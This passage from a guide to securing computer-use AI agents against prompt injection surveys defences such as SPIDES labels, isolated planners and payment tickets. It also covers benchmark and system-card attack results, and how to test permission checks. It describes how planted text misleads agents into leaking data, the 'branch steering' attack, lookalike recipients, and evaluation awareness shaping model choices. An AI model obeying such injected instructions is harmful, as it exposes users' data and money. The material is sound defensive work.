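A ticket can't tell whether the agent requested an effect because the employee wanted it or because a supplier's note suggested it. Information-flow control, an approach from the 1970s, addresses this by tracking where data came from and where it may go. Each piece of data carries two labels. One records whether an untrusted person could have influenced it, and the other lists who may receive it. When an agent reads a new item x, its working memory C takes on the stricter of the two labels:

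- C is still trusted only if both C and x were trusted.
- readers(C) becomes readers(C) ∩ readers(x), the recipients that both lists allow.

Suppose the expense assistant reads bank details that only the employee and the claims portal may receive, then reads an untrusted note from a supplier. Its memory is now untrusted, and anything it writes may go only to the employee or the portal. The software doesn't have to decide whether the note contained an attack.

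In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this to browser agents. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the parts of their pages. A shop might label its prices as trusted, its customer reviews as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES hides untrusted and confidential text from the agent behind placeholders such as "var_2". The agent can pass a placeholder to a separate model that has no tools. It can also ask to see the text itself, but its memory then takes on the text's labels.

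The agent's permissions then depend on the action. The agent may click or submit a form on a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. It may type data into a page if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent or if the site is on the data's list of readers. SPIDES asks the user about anything else. The typing rule lets an agent that has read nothing untrusted send confidential data anywhere, so SPIDES doesn't protect against an honest mistake about the recipient.

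### The case against relying on origins

Zverev and colleagues argue that origins are the wrong basis for a browser agent's main security policy, and support this with two tasks. In the harmless task, the agent had to check a discount on a deals website against the regular price on a shopping search engine, which meant carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard, the origin-based defence described earlier, requested approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES requested no approval in 21 of its runs.

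In the harmful one, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard never requested permission, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES prevented the leak every time. Even if the agent had read the message and typed in the address, SPIDES would have blocked the click on "Save changes" because untrusted text had influenced that click.

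These two tasks were hand-picked, and the first is misleading about how often each defence interrupts people. Over the whole benchmark, SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, while SOPGuard needed only 0.22 because it lets more through. When the researchers added enough approval requests to give every defence the same protection, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with every model at limits of up to eight approvals per task.

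The benchmark has 28 artificial websites, 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks, and Zverev and colleagues ran it with five recent models. The attack success rate was 0% with SPIDES and 53.2% to 73.2% with SOPGuard. The SOPGuard figures are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, because the test assumed that the agent would follow any instruction it could read.

SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks. Compared with using no defence, the completion rate fell by about 11 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Terra. It rose by about 9 points with Claude Opus 5.5, because SPIDES hid many of the passwords and phishing messages that sometimes made the model refuse to work. The cost per task roughly doubled.

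All of this depends on the labels, because SPIDES treats anything unlabeled on a trusted site as trusted and public. If an operator forgot to label a comment section, hostile comments would reach the agent as trusted text. SPIDES also lists readers by website rather than by person, so it can't always distinguish a message to a colleague from one to a stranger on the same service. The tests assumed a user who answers every approval request correctly, which few employees would do when faced with 1.84 requests per task, day after day.

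### Planners that see little or nothing of the screen

Another way to keep hostile text from influencing the agent's decisions is to divide the work between two models. One model plans but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads the screen but can't act.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which also reported the fake cookie notice described earlier, takes this to an extreme. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write the entire plan before any model reads the screen, including what to do if a cookie notice appears or a click fails. Ordinary code carries out the plan. It queries the screen-reading model for details such as where a button is or whether the login page is open, then follows the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran.

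A planted instruction cannot add a step to such a plan, but the agent becomes much less flexible. The researchers took 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With the planner isolated, it completed 31 of them (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) within five attempts. The first figure is the relevant one for payments, because a company can't let an agent submit a claim five times and keep the best result. Stronger planning models did better, so the models of late 2026 may score higher.

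An attacker can still influence which branch the code follows by showing the screen-reading model something false. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the model's answer with the page structure and asking a second model for confirmation, but some of their attacks got past both checks. If the expense assistant's plan said "submit if the totals match", a supplier who could fake a matching total would get the claim submitted without adding any instructions.

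*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, a system that lets the planner see part of the screen. It starts from an allowlist of web domains and email contacts. It then covers the whole screenshot and uncovers only what the site's operator or the application controls, such as menus and buttons. Reviews, messages and posts stay covered, even on a listed site, and the agent can't click or type there. In a test on 160 screens, no untrusted free text got through, but the system's rules also covered 62% or 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules.

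The screen-reading model may extract a value from the covered text, such as an email address or a date, but the planner can't use it for anything important until the software has confirmed it. The software works out the expected value from a trusted source, without looking at the extracted value, and then compares the two. For a colleague's address, for example, the trusted source is the user's contact book. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but can't get a false address accepted unless the contact book already contains it.

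Seip and colleagues tested this on 185 tasks with planted attacks, using two planning models, and no attack succeeded against it. In 65 of the tasks, the hostile text claimed that the user's task required a harmful step. With the planning model Qwen3.8-27B, an unprotected agent completed 95.4% of those 65 tasks, but the attack succeeded in at least one of three runs on 46.2%. SA-CUA completed 86.2%, and their version of the blind planner completed 18.5%.

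In another 78 tasks, the attacker tried to substitute a false value of the right kind, such as a lookalike email address. Even a strong model can fall for this. In a separate trial of ten difficult tasks from across the test sets, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, but Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impostor whose email address resembled a colleague's.

SA-CUA's completion rate fell much more on tasks without any attack. It completed 30.6% or 38.9% of a small set of OSWorld tasks, depending on the planning model, compared with 58.3% without protection. On 99 web tasks, it completed about 50%, compared with over 90%. Many of these tasks required the agent to act on information it could not confirm elsewhere. The researchers give the example of buying a laptop that meets a certain condition, when the only way to check the condition is to read the seller's description.

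SA-CUA also doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still put private information in a public post. Outsiders can publish on GitHub, but SA-CUA still treats it as a reference source for some values because many tasks would otherwise be impossible.

### What each design costs

The table compares these designs. The researchers used different tasks and models, so the figures for lost tasks give only a rough idea of the differences.

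| Design | What the user still has to trust | Harmless tasks lost | Approvals requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's check before each click | That any harmful change is visible on the screen | Not measured, though it stopped nothing in 30 harmless trials | None, but a changed screen cancels the click |
| Zhu and Wang's tickets | The list of routes, the conversion of requests into effects, and the records of the system that acts | Not measured with a working agent | Not measured |
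| SPIDES | Website operators' labels, the list of trusted sites, and the user's own answers | From 11 points fewer completed to 9 points more | 1.84 per completed task |
| SA-CUA | The listed sites and contacts, the rules for uncovering the screen, and the reference sources | 19 to 42 points fewer completed | None during a task, but vague tasks go back to the user |
| Foerster and colleagues' advance plan | The answers of the model that reads the screen | 72% lost on the first attempt, 43% within five | None in the tests |

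SA-CUA and the advance plan avoid approval requests by giving up on tasks that SPIDES would ask about. Which approach is better depends on whether someone is available to answer and likely to read the question. For an agent that works overnight, failing the task is usually better than asking.

The designs also differ in who has to implement them. SPIDES needs website operators to label their pages, and Zhu and Wang's tickets need a change to the system that carries out the action. A company can do both for its own portal but can't make a supplier or the operator of a public website do either. SA-CUA and the advance plan need nothing from website operators, so they are more practical for an agent that works on other people's sites.

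### The expense assistant's payment rule

Submitting a claim is the step that costs money, and the company controls the portal that receives it. Zhu and Wang's tickets therefore suit it well. The company could add this rule:

6. The portal accepts a claim from the agent only with a single-use ticket from the company's policy server. The ticket records the employee, the claim number and its current version, the amount, the bank account that will receive the money, and the web form as the route. When the claim arrives, the portal compares all of this with the claim as it now stands and accepts or rejects it in the same step. The server issues a ticket without asking only if the amount matches the company card's record of the purchase. Otherwise, the employee must approve the claim under rule 5.

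The portal has to distinguish the agent from the employee, so the agent needs its own login for acting on the employee's behalf. That login should not be able to submit a claim in any other way, or change a bank account at all.

In the earlier train-fare example, a supplier's email misled the model into entering $420 instead of $42. The submission rule would allow that claim, but the policy server finds $42 in the card record and sends the employee a request that shows $420. If somebody changes the bank account after the server has issued the ticket, the portal rejects the claim because the details no longer match. If the connection fails and the agent gets no response, it looks up the claim's status, and a second submission with the same details can't lead to a second payment.

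The comparison with the card record is borrowed from SA-CUA. It is needed because a ticket only guarantees that the amount stays the same, not that it was right. The supplier's email can't alter the card record, but if the supplier really did charge the card $420, the record and the claim will agree, and someone in finance has to notice. Cash purchases have no card record, so each needs an approval. A company whose staff often pay in cash would have to find another source to compare with or accept more interruptions.

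Before relying on the rule, the company should list every program that can write to its payments database. LedgerDesk may be one of them, if the accounts staff use it to post payments. The application rule lets the agent click in LedgerDesk, and a payment posted there would never reach the portal's check. The simplest solution is to give the agent a LedgerDesk login that can't post anything.

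## Testing a policy and reading the results

The expense assistant's six rules offer no protection unless the software enforces them. Before relying on them, the company needs to test separately whether the software refuses a false name and how easily an outsider can mislead the model. In a combined test, the model might ignore a hostile message and never propose the forbidden action, so the test would pass even if the permission check did nothing.

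The company can test the check alone by replacing the model with a short script that proposes each forbidden action, as if an outsider had already fooled the model. It can then reconnect the model and run complete tasks.

### A safe copy of the workplace

The tests should run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company can reset after each run. It should contain only invented claims and accounts, and have no connection to the internet or the real payments database. An internal directory can direct test addresses to copies of websites, so nobody has to register a lookalike domain. Published tests use similar stand-ins. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a mock file of bank details to protect, and *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* used rebuilt phishing sites because real ones often disappear.

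The test copy needs the same software versions and settings as the live system, and the tester should record the settings actually in effect. Anthropic says that Gray Swan, a security company that tests its models, found that some runs labeled as having extended reasoning turned off had used it because a default had changed.

The table gives a first set of cases for the expense assistant. None of the stand-ins can do any harm.

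| Case | Stand-in | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved target | A copy of the claims portal at its usual address | The agent fills in and submits an invented claim |
| Unapproved target | A blank form at an address on no list | The software refuses to open it |
| Same name | A program called LedgerDesk that only counts clicks, signed with a test certificate | The software refuses the first click |
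| Loose match | A page whose longer address begins with claims.example.com | The software refuses to open it |
| Right name, outsider's content | A supplier's note on the portal that gives a $42 fare as $420 | If the agent enters $420, the employee receives a request showing that amount |
| Change after approval | A bank account that changes after the server issues a ticket | The portal rejects the claim |

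The test includes the approved target because software that refused everything would pass all the other cases. The tester should try this target first and last, since an agent that crashed halfway through would also avoid the forbidden targets and appear to pass. The other rules need their own versions of these cases. For the receipt tool, for instance, the tester can change one word of the approved definition and confirm that the software suspends the tool.

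Cases that involve a change need several runs, with the change made at a different moment in each, because the gap between check and use may be very short. If the check accepts a false name even once, the company should fix the fault, however low the average failure rate is.

### Three names for every action

For each action, the log should record the name displayed to the person or the model, the name the software checked, and the target that received the action. The record of the receiving target has to come from that target, because the agent's software may have a record only of the intended target. The log should also include the times of the check and the action, and the rule that allowed the action.

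These invented entries show how the three names can reveal a fault.

| Name displayed | Name checked | What received the action | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| LedgerDesk | LedgerDesk, signed with the test certificate | The test program | The rule ignores the publisher |
| claims.example.com | claims.example.com | A frame from survey.example.com | The software checked only the address bar, or the page changed after the check |
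| LedgerDesk | Terminal | Terminal | The approval prompt takes its name from the wrong place |
| Finder | None | Finder | An exemption, or a route that avoids the check |
| claims.example.com | claims.example.com | The real portal, with $420 instead of $42 | No fault in the name, so the tester has to look at what the agent read |

The company can look for the same patterns once the agent is in use. The simplest test is to compare the number of claims the portal received from the agent with the number the check allowed. If the portal received more, some claims bypassed the check. A long delay between a check and its action also deserves attention, as does a familiar program name with a new publisher. Repeated refusals of addresses that resemble an approved one may mean that somebody is probing the policy.

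### What the main benchmarks measure

A company can borrow test designs from public benchmarks, but their scores mostly describe models that are now old.

VPI-Bench has 306 test cases, set on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task and leaves it unsupervised, and the agent encounters an attacker's instruction in a pop-up, message or email. About 72% of the cases require access to the computer beyond the browser. On some platforms, the attacks deceived agents with full computer access up to 51% of the time, and agents confined to the browser up to 100% of the time. Cao and colleagues found that warnings in the system prompt were largely ineffective.

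Testers count attempts separately from successes because an agent that tries to leak a file but can't find the upload button has still obeyed the attacker, and a more capable version might succeed.

RedTeamCUA combines web and desktop tests, so it can follow an attack that begins with text on a website and ends with damage on the computer.

OS-Blind, the benchmark in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, has 300 tasks with harmless instructions. The danger comes from the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing page, or from the result of the task, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful in 73.0% of tasks, and in 92.7% when it worked as part of a multi-agent system. Safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps, so a company should include long tasks in its own tests.

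The 73.0% is the share of tasks in which at least one of three runs caused harm. The rate for a single run could therefore be anywhere from about 24%, if each failed task went wrong only once, to 73%, if each went wrong every time.

The 64 phishing tasks show most clearly what a permission policy could add. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 75.0% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 57.8%, where failing meant submitting personal information, not just opening the page. An exact-origin rule like the expense assistant's would have stopped the agent from typing on any page whose origin was not on the rule's list.

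*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in tests that plant hostile text in one fixed place. An agent that takes a different route never sees the text, and the test records the agent as safe. When an expert chose the place, three phone agents missed the text in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks. Choosing a place to suit each agent's usual route reduced this to between 3.6% and 6.0%. A company should log whether the agent saw the planted content, and should not count a run as a pass if it didn't.

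MobileProbe has 83 cases across 12 apps, 44 with hostile text and 39 with fake dialogs. It revises each attack in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 15 rounds. These attacks succeeded in 85.1% to 86.3% of cases against agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro or GUI-Owl 1.5 8B, a small open-weight model. Templates from older benchmarks succeeded in 6.8% to 34.5%. When attacks aimed at stealing or altering data succeeded against Gemini, the agent still finished 68.1% of the user tasks it could do without an attack, so a completed task is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

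Jin and colleagues rated the reliability of forged app names and icons as "low", and that of hostile text, fake dialogs and overlays as "high". Their measure of reliability is whether the attack stays on the screen long enough to appear in the agent's screenshot, and they also noted that a forged name cannot carry complex instructions. They didn't test forged names or icons, so the rating is their judgment rather than a test result. It doesn't show that agents recognise counterfeits, and several of the phone agents that Wu and colleagues tested failed to recognise them.

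### Results in system cards

A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives separate results for different kinds of work. The safeguards in the last column check what the agent reads for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Where the attacks came from | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
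|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | A fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios |
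| Browser use, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | None |

Only the coding and computer-use tests had attackers that adapted to the scenarios. Adaptation was limited even there, since Gray Swan trained an earlier version of the coding attacker against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. The browser result is encouraging, but an attacker trained against the current safeguards might have done better.

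The coding figure also shows why a company should test the whole product. When a safety filter stops Fable 5.1 from answering a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every successful attack in that row came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although the filter may have diverted the most hostile requests.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results for attacks that hide instructions in material agents process. These attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The rates come from OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure the probability of a breach in a company's own system.

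On the Gray Swan benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate among the models from other developers, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anyone choosing Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 needs results for that exact model, because newer models are not always harder to mislead. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 about nine times as often as against the older Claude Sonnet 5. Fable 5.2's card has a section on prompt injection, which is listed in the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

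Older scores are useful mainly as a historical record. In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on known attacks, but a developer can train a model to resist those without making it safe from new ones. The test can also change. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The figure for the same model was 4.8% in the September card, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

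The Decoder based its headline on a result in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. When Anthropic tried the newer browser attacks on Opus 5, they succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios, even with safeguards. Opus 5 may well be good at resisting browser attacks, but the 129-scenario result alone could not show that anyone had solved the problem.

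Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits. Those audits did not measure prompt injection, and the finding doesn't show whether awareness made the model safer or less safe. Ordinary code can't recognise a test, which is another reason to test the permission check without the model.

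### A misled model and an accepted name

VPI-Bench, OS-Blind and MobileProbe, along with the pop-up study and MCPTox described earlier, measure what the agent does but not whether a permission check accepted a false name. The system cards report how often attacks succeed, but they don't distinguish attacks in which a check accepted a lookalike from those in which it correctly recognised a site that had hostile text on it.

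Some tests do cover the check itself, such as CodeAnt's test of the Finder exemption and the phone-app tests by Wu and colleagues, but each is limited to particular products. A company has to run its own test on the version it plans to use.

Both results matter because an attack usually has to get past both the model and the check:

chance of harm = chance of misleading the model × chance that the check then allows the action

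If an outsider misleads a strong model in 2% of attempts and a broken check allows every resulting action, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. If the outsider misleads a weaker model in 20% of attempts but a working check stops 99 of every 100 resulting actions, the attack succeeds only 0.2% of the time. To measure how often the check fails, testers have to use false names that an attacker chose, not random errors.

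### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the company runs the complete agent through 60 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials, this gives 4.9%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

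An attacker can also try more than once. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts. The last column of the table applies this formula to each upper bound.

| Trials with no successful attack | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
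| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A company that saw no successful attacks in 60 trials can't rule out that an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

Only trials in which the agent encountered the attack count toward n. If agents missed the planted text as often as GUI-Owl did when the expert chose its location, 60 runs would include only about 46 such trials, and the upper bound would rise to 6.3%.

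The trials also have to represent the situations the company cares about. If it repeats one attack on one page 300 times, it learns very little about other pages. Anthropic's computer-use test made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. For estimating how many new scenarios an attacker could exploit, the sample size is closer to 14. Even if every attempt had failed, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios would have been about 19%, assuming the 14 were a random sample.

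For a permission check written in ordinary code, 300 identical trials prove no more than one unless timing affects the result. The tester should instead vary the names, routes and timing of changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by using each failure to choose the next attempt. OpenAI trained such an attacker for its Atlas browser, using reinforcement learning to reward strategies that work. In MobileProbe, attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85.1% of the time with revision after each failure and 28.5% without it. A test with a fixed list of attacks can miss most of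 what an adaptive attacker would find.

The formula can also overstate the risk from repeated attempts, because attempts aren't independent when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent and each had succeeded 17.8% of the time, an attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight. The scenarios still unbroken after eight attempts must have been harder than average. Since the formula can be wrong in either direction, a company can't estimate the risk from repeated attempts using a single-attempt score.

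Once an attacker finds something that works, the chance of success on the next attempt may be close to 100%, and the same message may work on every employee's agent. Sending the same email to 1,000 employees is therefore not equivalent to running 1,000 independent trials.

The company can make it harder for an outsider to learn by trial and error by limiting the number of attempts. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target's system, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. But someone has to read the log to detect them. The expense assistant's software could hold a supplier's messages for review after several refused actions, and an administrator could add whatever the supplier tried to the test cases.

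The company should rerun those cases after any update to the model, the agent's software, the portal or the policy. It should also give a tester time to develop new attacks against the current version and let them revise each attack after it fails. The tester should work on the isolated copy and record how many attempts each successful attack took.
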